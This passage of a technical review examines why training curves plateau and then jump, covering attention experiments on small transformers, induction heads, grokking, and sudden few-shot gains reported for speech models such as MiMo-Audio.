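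$d$ is better read as the number of independent directions that the projector has to get right. The random vectors in the toy task vary equally in every direction, while the vectors from a trained encoder are highly structured. A good encoder might therefore have a small effective $d$ despite its wide vectors, which would fit the early jumps with Whisper Large and WavLM Large. Issam and colleagues found that Qwen's word vectors vary in fewer directions than Llama's and that a projector learned to match Qwen's sooner, which also fits this reading. But nobody has measured the effective $d$ for any of Ma and colleagues' runs, so it can be chosen afterwards to suit the result.

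With the speech system's dimensions, $T=300$ and $d=6{,}400$ (the width of five joined Whisper Large vectors), the transformer law predicts a plateau of about 6 million steps. Ma and colleagues' frozen system jumped after 1,000 steps, with the same optimiser family and the same maximum learning rate of 0.0001. For the formula to give 1,000 steps, $d$ would have to be about 8. The law comes from small transformers that start from random weights, and it was not meant for systems like this one. Still, the size of the gap suggests that pretraining has already completed nearly all of the learning that causes the delay in the toy task.

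The two families of theory differ on which words a speech model should learn to hear first. In Zucchet and colleagues' equations, the model learns frequent items first, because the mapping for them improves soonest and draws attention to the right place. In the two-input theory, the strongest corrections come from words that the preceding text doesn't predict, often rare names and nouns. Both theories would favour early learning of a common word in an unexpected place. Grouping transcript tokens by frequency and by how well the LLM predicts them without sound would show which group starts to improve first, and whether the others follow within a few steps or a few thousand.

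## Experiments on small transformers that lengthen or shorten the plateau

In Zucchet and colleagues' equations, the plateau disappears if attention is on the right position from the start. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) ran a similar test on small transformers. They trained the models on tasks with a known correct attention pattern and changed how strongly the models followed that pattern to see how the plateau changed.

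### Adding neighbouring numbers

In their main task, the model receives 16 random numbers between 1 and 16, followed by a separator. It has to copy the first number and then write the sum of each neighbouring pair, subtracting 17 from any sum of 17 or more. Here is the task with five numbers instead of 16:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 5 | 14 | 9 | 3 | 16 |
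| Working | copy 5 | 5 + 14 = 19 | 14 + 9 = 23 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 3 + 16 = 19 |
| Correct output | 5 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 2 |

The model has one single-head attention layer, followed by a small two-layer network that processes each position separately. Gopalani and Hu left softmax out of the attention layer because other researchers had attributed such plateaus to it. They kept the learning rate constant at 0.0001, so warm-up can't explain the shape of the curve.

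Each step used 256 newly generated sequences. There are $16^{16}$ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, so the model almost never saw the same one twice and had nothing to memorise. The loss still stayed flat for a long time, then fell suddenly as accuracy jumped.

### Repeated outputs and parallel hidden states

During the plateau, the model already gets the first output right, which only requires copying. A model that copied the first number and guessed the other 15 would have an accuracy of about 12%.

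The wrong outputs are also repetitive. Within about 50 steps, the share of outputs that match the next one rises to about 0.8, compared with about 0.06 in the correct answers.

The model's hidden states, the vectors from which it computes its predictions, also become alike. Gopalani and Hu measured this with cosine similarity,

$$\cos(h_i,h_j)=\frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert},$$

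which is 1 for parallel vectors. Averaged over all pairs of output positions except the first, it climbs to about 0.95. The model rescales each hidden state before it chooses a token, so nearly parallel states tend to give the same token whatever their lengths. That probably explains the repetition.

The vectors become parallel in the attention layer, not before it. This makes sense if each output position takes a roughly equal mixture of everything before it, because neighbouring positions then get almost the same mixture.

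The same behavior occurs without repetitive data. Gopalani and Hu also trained a model to write running totals, with inputs chosen so that the same output never came twice in a row. The model still used only a few different tokens, and the similarity reached 0.8. When the correct answer was the first number repeated 16 times, the loss had no noticeable plateau. Transformers seem to learn repetition very easily, but Gopalani and Hu don't settle why.

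What the model learns first depends on the task. In four-digit addition, the model first learned the leading digit of the sum, which is always 0 or 1. In rearranging a list into a given order, it first learned to write the right numbers in the wrong order, so it was already using part of its input during the plateau.

### The attention progress measure

In the correct attention pattern, each output attends only to the one or two input numbers that determine it. Let $A_{ij}$ be the attention from output position $i$ to position $j$, and let $\Omega$ be the set of correct pairs. Gopalani and Hu define

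$$\text{attention progress}=\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}|A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)}|A_{ij}|}.$$

The measure uses absolute values because attention can be negative without softmax. If every output attended equally to all the positions available to it, the measure would be about 0.08.

Attention progress rose from near 0 to near 0.8 during training, more gradually than the loss fell. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely moved, but attention progress rose noticeably while repetition and cosine similarity declined.

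### Changing attention during training

This timing suggests that attention holds the model back, but it doesn't establish causation. To test this, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention at the correct positions by a constant throughout training. If those positions had 8% of the attention, multiplying by 10 would raise their share to nearly half, and multiplying by 0.2 would cut it to less than 2%.

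In a second set of experiments, the researchers copied some of the weights from a fully trained model into a new model, kept them fixed, and trained the rest from random values.

| Change | Plateau | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | Long | Peaks at about 0.95 |
| Correct attention × 10 | Shorter | Peaks briefly at about 0.6 |
| Correct attention × 0.5 or × 0.2 | Longer | Stays high for longer |
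| Trained embeddings, query and key weights | None | Up to about 0.45 |
| The same, plus trained value and output weights of the attention layer | None | Up to about 0.15 |
| Trained later network, or trained embeddings without the attention weights | Still long | Still high |

Multiplying attention by 10 also strengthens the corrections that flow through those positions, which alone could explain the faster learning in the first set of experiments. The second set avoids this problem. A model that started with the correct attention had no plateau, but one that started with the correct later network still did. The attention weights had this effect only when the model also started with trained embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens and their positions), and the embeddings didn't help without the attention weights.

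Plateaus also appeared in models with up to six layers, in models with several heads, and when training used plain gradient descent instead of Adam. The plateau was longer with softmax.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports a similar experiment on a different task. The model predicts how a row of coloured cells changes over time, where each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With rows of 512 cells, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct cells, the plateau lasted about 100 steps for every row length they tried.

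### How one run can be both abrupt and gradual

Gopalani and Hu's results complicate the dispute about measures, because learning in the same run was abrupt when measured by loss and gradual when measured by attention. The loss itself fell suddenly, so the jump can't be the kind of artefact that Schaeffer and colleagues described. But the model's attention had already been improving for at least 100 steps.

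The choice of measure also matters inside the model, since another way of scoring attention might have risen more sharply. The effect of changing attention is therefore stronger evidence than the smoothness of one curve. Such measures also have a practical limit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers usually work them out from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Gopalani and Hu had to know the correct pattern before they could measure progress towards it.

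Changes inside the model can also be abrupt. In another task in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, the model predicts several output bits, each of which depends on whether three particular input bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The total loss dropped suddenly each time the model learned an output bit. At the drop the researchers examined most closely, the attention of two heads also sharpened abruptly.

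### Early training of Pythia and OLMo

Gopalani and Hu looked for the same symptoms in Pythia and OLMo, two families of language models whose developers published checkpoints from early training. They tested four Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 100 science questions, generating eight tokens for each. At the start of training, the average cosine similarity between the hidden states was 0.4 to 0.65. Within a few steps it rose above 0.9, and many answers just repeated a single token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2 7B, the similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600.

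Repetition and parallel hidden states also occur in large models trained on ordinary text, but this doesn't show that slow learning of attention causes them. A simpler explanation is that a language model first learns which tokens are common, so early in training it makes much the same prediction at every position.

The Pythia experiments in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* provide better evidence about attention. For each task, the researchers found the first checkpoint that could do it and copied the attention patterns of 16 heads into the previous checkpoint, usually from 1,000 steps earlier. This was enough to bring the earlier checkpoint's performance up to the later one's. The tasks were simple, such as continuing a repeated sequence, and the models had at most 410 million parameters.

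### Induction heads

The best-known sudden change in language-model training is the formation of induction heads. When a token appears a second time, an induction head finds its first appearance and copies the token that followed it. If a text contains "Captain Orlov" and later "Captain", the head makes "Orlov" more likely.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. Early on, the models suddenly became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and induction heads formed at the same time. Architectural changes that shifted the timing of one also shifted the other. Olsson and colleagues consider their evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models, but mostly correlational for large ones.

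Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied the parts of this process in a two-layer model. Each input shows two handwritten characters with labels, then one of the characters again, and the model must give its label. There are five possible labels, so random guessing gives 20% accuracy. Accuracy first levelled off at 50%, because the model had learned to pick one of the two labels in the input but had not learned which one was right. Accuracy then jumped to 99.99%.

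To find out what caused the plateau, they supplied parts of the computation in finished form from the first step and had the model learn the rest. They concluded that three parts have to develop together: one links each label to the character before it, one matches the repeated character to its first appearance, and one copies the label to the output. When they supplied everything except the copying, the loss fell smoothly, with no plateau.

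A toy version shows why. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be three numbers whose product should be 1. Training on squared error changes $a$ at the rate

$$\dot a = bc\,(1-abc).$$

The rate is about 0.01 if all three start at 0.1, about 0.1 if $c$ is already 1, and 0.9 if both $b$ and $c$ are already 1. Each part therefore learns much faster once the others have been learned.

Supplying the correct attention pattern in the first layer alone made little difference in Singh and colleagues' model, which also qualifies Gopalani and Hu's result. The plateau disappeared only when two parts of the mechanism were already in place. The loss fell fairly smoothly when only the copying was left to learn, and also when only the matching was left.

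Later work shows that the timing is predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted the number of training updates before induction heads form:

$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ is their length in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates. Doubling the batch reduces it to about 2,200, though the model then reads more text in total. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

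In these runs, the heads' attention also changed abruptly. The rank of the correct token improved shortly before accuracy did, so counting only the model's top guess delayed the jump in accuracy a little but didn't create it.

The jump doesn't seem to need special training examples. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which examples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training. Influential examples from earlier or later stages worked just as well when moved into the 100 steps when the heads emerged. The heads kept developing during those steps even without 95% of the examples.

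### Grokking and hidden progress

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out exactly what one network had learned through grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only later gets new ones right. This network added two numbers and gave the remainder after division by 113. They trained it repeatedly on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

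The trained network represents numbers as angles on a circle, at five different frequencies, and adds them by adding rotations. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with only those five frequencies, and how much worse it did on its training examples without them.

| Epochs | Ordinary losses | Change inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | Memorises the training examples |
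| 1,400–9,400 | Both flat | Comes to rely on the five frequencies |
| 9,400–14,000 | Test loss suddenly drops | Loses the memorised solution |

The method that solves new problems was therefore in place well before the test loss dropped, but Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the drop would come.

Grokking is a poor model for the speech jump, despite the similar curves. It needs training examples that the network can memorise, and in these experiments it also needed weight decay or some other pressure towards simpler solutions. Ma and colleagues used no weight decay, and most of their jumps came before any recording had repeated. Later research has linked grokking more closely to these conditions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an explanation in which weight decay favours the general solution over the memorised one because the general solution needs smaller weights.

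An earlier study is closer to speech training because its networks got new data at every step. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks to find a few relevant bits among many irrelevant ones. The error stayed near chance for a long time and then collapsed. They show mathematically that training gradually strengthens the relevant bits while the error hardly changes. If the networks had been trying solutions at random until one worked, some runs should have succeeded almost immediately, but none of a million runs did.

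They also found that the time of the jump depended mostly on the network's starting weights and much less on which examples it saw. If the same is true of projectors, researchers who repeat a speech run would need to change the starting weights as well as the order of the recordings, or they would underestimate how much the timing varies.

### How far the comparison with speech goes

Like these small transformers, Ma and colleagues' models at 40% accuracy get the easy tokens right and the rest wrong. However, Gopalani and Hu's model had to learn its partial solution, whereas an LLM starts with its text prior.

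Singh and colleagues' model was using its input during its 50% plateau, but not well enough to pick the right label. A speech model at 40% might likewise use the audio to estimate something like the rough length of the transcript, without being able to tell which word comes next.

There is little evidence of repetition in speech models. Khurdula and colleagues write that their system's output went from "repeated fragments" to fluent text, and that at one stage its speech vectors corresponded only to common words. But their diffusion model can also repeat itself after training, when a transcript is shorter than the space the model has to fill. Their first system, which never learned to use the audio, wrote fluent text. Ma and colleagues published no transcripts, attention patterns or hidden states from the plateau.

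In a speech system, parallel vectors are also more likely at the projector's output than in the LLM's hidden states. Given the correct earlier words, a pretrained LLM already predicts different tokens at different positions, so its hidden states there are unlikely to be parallel. If all the projector's output vectors for a recording were nearly parallel, they could give the LLM very little information about which word came when. Checking for this would take only a few saved projectors and some recordings.

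Changing attention during speech training would be harder but possible. Software can detect when each word in a recording begins and ends, so researchers could strengthen the LLM's attention to the speech vectors for the next word. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) similarly adjusted attention in models that were already trained, concentrating late-layer attention on fewer speech vectors without changing the total attention to speech. This widened the gap between the scores of the possible answers. No published study has tried such a change while a projector is training.

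The result might not match Gopalani and Hu's. In their model, the layers that still had to learn came after attention, so they received the right inputs as soon as attention was correct. A projector comes before the LLM's attention layers, so even perfect attention would at first deliver vectors that carry no information about the words. But it would send the correction for each word to the right part of the recording, which could shorten the plateau.

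## Abrupt gains reported in large-scale audio pretraining

The largest training run with a reported jump produced MiMo-Audio, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes in and generates both text and speech. In *MiMo-Audio*, Xiaomi's LLM-Core team (2025) reports training it on more than 100 million hours of audio, about 100,000 times as much as Ma and colleagues used. Scores on several tasks stayed negligible until about 0.7 trillion tokens of training, then rose sharply.

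### Four tasks with spoken answers

MiMo-Audio starts from a text LLM, MiMo-7B-Base. A tokenizer turns each second of sound into 25 frames of eight discrete codes each. A small encoder then packs every four frames into one vector, so the LLM receives 6.25 vectors a second. For speech output, a 16-layer decoder turns each of the LLM's output vectors into codes for four frames.

The tests were few-shot, which means that the input contains several worked examples and the model's parameters don't change. The published chart follows four scores during training:

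| Test | Worked examples | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechMMLU, text to speech | 5 | Answer a written exam question aloud | Accuracy |
| SpeechMMLU, speech to speech | 5 | Answer a spoken exam question aloud | Accuracy |
| Voice conversion | 16 | Say speaker A's sentence in speaker B's voice | Similarity to B's voice |
| Speech translation | 16 | Turn spoken English into spoken Chinese | COMET, an automatic rating of translations |

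Xiaomi made SpeechMMLU by converting 8,549 MMLU questions to speech with synthetic voices. In the voice-conversion examples, speakers A and B say the same sentences, and the model has to work out from these pairs how to convert a new sentence from A.

Xiaomi describes a "sharp, non-linear surge" after the threshold, followed by steadier improvement that then levels off, and calls this a "phase transition". The phrase "GPT-3 moment" refers to OpenAI's 2020 model, which showed that a text model could learn many tasks from a few examples. Voice conversion was not among MiMo-Audio's training tasks, so Xiaomi takes the surge as evidence that a speech model can generalise in the same way with enough data.

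### Where 0.7 trillion tokens falls

In the first of two pretraining stages, Xiaomi trained the encoder and the LLM on 1.2 trillion text tokens and 1.4 trillion speech tokens, but calculated the loss only on text. In the second, it added the speech decoder and a loss on audio, and trained on 2.6 trillion text tokens and 2.4 trillion audio tokens. All four tasks on the chart require spoken output, which the model began to learn only in this second stage.

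The horizontal axis in *MiMo-Audio* is labeled "Train Tokens" and runs to about 2 trillion. *MiMo-Audio* doesn't specify which stage or kind of token the axis counts, but the training schedule rules out some possibilities.

| If the axis counts | 0.7 trillion falls | Had the model begun learning to speak? |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens from the start of stage one | 27% of the way through stage one | No |
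| Speech tokens from the start of stage one | Halfway through stage one | No |
| All tokens from the start of stage two | 14% of the way through stage two | Yes |
| Audio tokens from the start of stage two | 29% of the way through stage two | Yes |

If the chart comes from the main run, the surge must have happened in stage two. At 16.8 million tokens per update, it came after about 42,000 updates if the axis counts all tokens, or 87,000 if it counts only audio. By then the model had trained on roughly 15 million or 31 million hours of audio in that stage, respectively. Warm-up had ended long before, after about 1% of the stage, or 0.05 trillion tokens.

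All four scores had to start near zero, whatever knowledge or understanding the model already had, because the order of training left the decoder untrained when stage two began. Xiaomi nevertheless treats the rise from that baseline as a direct sign of new general abilities.

The finished model's results also suggest that, once it had learned to speak, answering aloud was little harder than answering in text. With text questions, it scored 72.5% on SpeechMMLU for text answers and 71.5% for spoken ones. With spoken questions, it scored 69.5% for text answers and 69.1% for spoken ones. The chart omits the test with spoken questions and text answers, which the model could have attempted during stage one. That curve would show whether its ability to use knowledge from speech also appeared suddenly.

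Unlike the September version, the December version of *MiMo-Audio* specifies that the model alternates between five text tokens and five speech vectors when it generates speech. Once the text is complete, the model generates the rest of the speech. If the tests used the same method, a spoken answer was largely a reading of a text answer that the model had just written.

Learning to speak probably doesn't account for the whole delay, though. In *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models*, Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026) trained a much smaller model that also writes text slightly ahead of its speech. After one pass through 10,000 hours of recordings, a speech recogniser could turn its output into reasonably coherent text. MiMo-Audio trained on at least 1,500 times as much audio in stage two before its surge, so it could probably produce intelligible speech well before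 then. It may instead have lacked the ability to follow the worked examples when the answer had to be spoken. That would be a real few-shot ability, but a narrower one than Xiaomi's description implies.

### What the scores and the chart leave open

A score near zero is well below the 25% that guessing would give on MMLU, so the model usually gave no answer that the scoring method could recognise. Kimi-Audio, another speech model in Xiaomi's comparison, scored 70.7% with text questions and text answers but 0.0% when it had to answer aloud, and a lack of knowledge is very unlikely to explain that difference. The first 25 points of MiMo-Audio's surge could therefore come from learning to answer in the required form, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments with Qwen. Much of the rest could follow quickly, because the LLM had already learned many of the answers.

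Unlike accuracy, the other two measures are continuous. Xiaomi's *MiMo-Audio-Eval Toolkit* uses a WavLM model to score voice conversion, and COMET gives partial credit to imperfect translations. A surge in these scores is therefore harder to explain by right-or-wrong scoring. But voice similarity doesn't measure whether the words are correct, and COMET works on text, so a recogniser has to transcribe the speech first, and a good translation in garbled speech would get a poor score. "Near-zero" also describes the translation curve only loosely, since its axis labels start at 45.

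All four scores rose at a similar point, which Xiaomi plausibly interprets as a sign of a shared speech ability. But every task depends on spoken output, so the four curves are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

Xiaomi doesn't report how many checkpoints it tested. Checkpoints 0.1 trillion tokens apart would have about 6,000 updates between them, enough that a gradual rise could look sudden. Xiaomi also reports only one run and gives no curve for the loss on audio or the probability of the correct answer. Because the surge came early in stage two, it doesn't show that the model needed all 100 million hours.

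### Other claims about speech models

Amazon researchers had earlier claimed emergence in text-to-speech synthesis. In *BASE TTS*, Łajszczak, Cámbara and colleagues (2024) built three versions of a model, varying both its size and the amount of training data, up to 1 billion parameters and 100,000 hours. An expert linguist rated them on sentences that are hard to read aloud well, including questions and sentences with foreign words or compound nouns. Łajszczak and colleagues report that natural intonation on such sentences began to appear with at least 10,000 hours of data and 500 million parameters.

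This is a claim about emergence with scale, but three models are too few to distinguish a jump from steady progress. The paper describes the improvement as "monotonic", which means only that each larger version did better than the last. Size and data changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

Chou and colleagues used a smoother measure of training progress. They transcribed their model's spoken continuations and measured the text's perplexity under a separate language model. Lower perplexity suggests more coherent speech. The model's internal text became coherent first, probably because the model started from a text LLM. Its speech improved more gradually and eventually caught up. A version without the text stream improved more slowly and levelled off at a much higher perplexity.

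They also compared finished models on one set of prompts:

| Change | Perplexity, speech only | Perplexity, speech with text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, 10,000 hours | 182.1 | 52.7 |
| 45,000 hours and longer training | 149.3 | 51.6 |
| 2.5 times as many parameters | 170.2 | 54.5 |

Adding text made far more difference than adding data or parameters. The results don't contradict Xiaomi's, since these models are small and Chou and colleagues didn't test few-shot learning. But the results show that a speech model can gain coherence gradually, at least by this measure.

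Few-shot learning from speech doesn't require 100 million hours of training audio. In *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) tested SpiRit-LM, an earlier 7-billion-parameter model trained on mixed sequences of speech and text. They gave it a written sentence with a spoken version, then a new sentence to read aloud. One example clearly improved the results, a second helped further, and more made little difference. Xiaomi says MiMo-Audio had ten times as much training data as the largest earlier open speech model, so SpiRit-LM must have been trained on far less.

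When Pouw and colleagues disabled the strongest induction heads, SpiRit-LM lost this ability completely. Induction heads form abruptly in text models, so they are an obvious candidate to explain a sudden gain in few-shot learning. However, MiMo-Audio started from a trained text LLM that probably already had them. If they were involved in its surge, the existing heads may have begun to work on speech. Nobody has tested this, and Pouw and colleagues studied only a finished model.

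### Transcriptions in the middle layers

A speech model can also acquire abilities it was not directly trained for. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) found that some models turn spoken words into text internally, although they were never trained to transcribe.

These models learn from interleaved sequences, in which some stretches of a sentence are text and others are discrete codes for speech. For example, "the monkey climbed" might be text, the next few words speech, and "tree" text again. Each word appears in only one form, so the sequences never pair a recording with its transcript. The model learns to predict the next token, whether it is text or speech.

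To see what the middle layers contain, Sternberg and colleagues used the logit lens. This method takes the vector $h_i^{(\ell)}$ at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ and applies the final normalisation and output matrix to it, as if it came from the last layer:

$$p_i^{(\ell)}=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{Norm}\bigl(h_i^{(\ell)}\bigr)\right).$$

In a model built from Llama 3.2 3B, speech codes got most of the probability in the first two layers and the last few. In the layers between, text tokens got most of it, often including the word being spoken. With the spoken prompt "The capital of the United Kingdom is", "London" also became readable, which was not in the prompt. Partial words sometimes appeared first, such as "king" before "kingdom".

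The correct word was among the ten most probable tokens for 62% of spoken words. This measure is generous because it counts a word that appears at any layer and any position within its sound. When Sternberg and colleagues looked only at the last position of each word, the figure fell to 34%. Unrelated words of similar frequency scored much lower under the same rules, so the many chances to find a match don't fully explain the result. Two other ways of reading the vectors also recovered the words, in both synthetic prompts and natural speech.

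The group then trained several versions for 20,000 steps each. The last three columns give the share of spoken words found among the top 1, 10 or 30 tokens.

| Starting weights | Training data | Top 1 | Top 10 | Top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text LLM | One-third interleaved | 32.7% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Text LLM | Two-thirds interleaved | 27.3% | 49.1% | 65.0% |
| Text LLM | Five-sixths interleaved | 0.0% | 2.7% | 17.0% |
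| Text LLM | Speech and text, not interleaved | 0.2% | 3.8% | 18.9% |
| Text LLM | Speech only | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.8% |
| Random | Speech and text, not interleaved | 0.0% | 5.8% | 25.3% |
| Random | One-third interleaved | 0.0% | 2.2% | 15.6% |

Strong transcription needed both a pretrained text LLM and interleaved data. It also nearly vanished when the interleaved share rose from two-thirds to five-sixths. Using the top 30 instead of the top 10 shrinks that drop but doesn't remove it, so the cut-off explains at most part of it. But each mixture had only one run, and the five-sixths version might have needed longer training. Random variation may matter too, since the publicly released model with one-third interleaved data reached 62% on the top-10 measure, 13 points more than the group's own version.

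Models with more readable transcriptions also tended to do better on spoken factual questions, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Sternberg and colleagues note that this correlation doesn't show that the models use the transcriptions. The study also doesn't show whether the ability appears suddenly, because it compares finished models rather than checkpoints.

Kumar and colleagues found mostly gibberish when they matched projected speech vectors to the LLM's input tokens, but the words might become readable a few layers later. Applying the logit lens to projectors saved before and after a jump would show whether and when that happens.

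### How these systems differ from a trained projector

In MiMo-Audio and the interleaved models, training also changes the LLM, which can develop new ways of processing speech. A jump in these models could come from changes to attention or other layers of the LLM, which can't happen in Ma and colleagues' models because their LLMs are frozen.

The training target also differs. MiMo-Audio's surge appears in tests separate from its training loss, so the loss could have fallen smoothly while those scores jumped. A projector's accuracy and loss, however, come from the same predictions.

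MiMo-Audio also took far more training to jump, at least 42,000 updates in its second stage, compared with 1,000 much smaller updates in Ma and colleagues' fastest reported run. It had no teacher forcing to help with its spoken answers, so its plateau could be near zero instead of around 40%.
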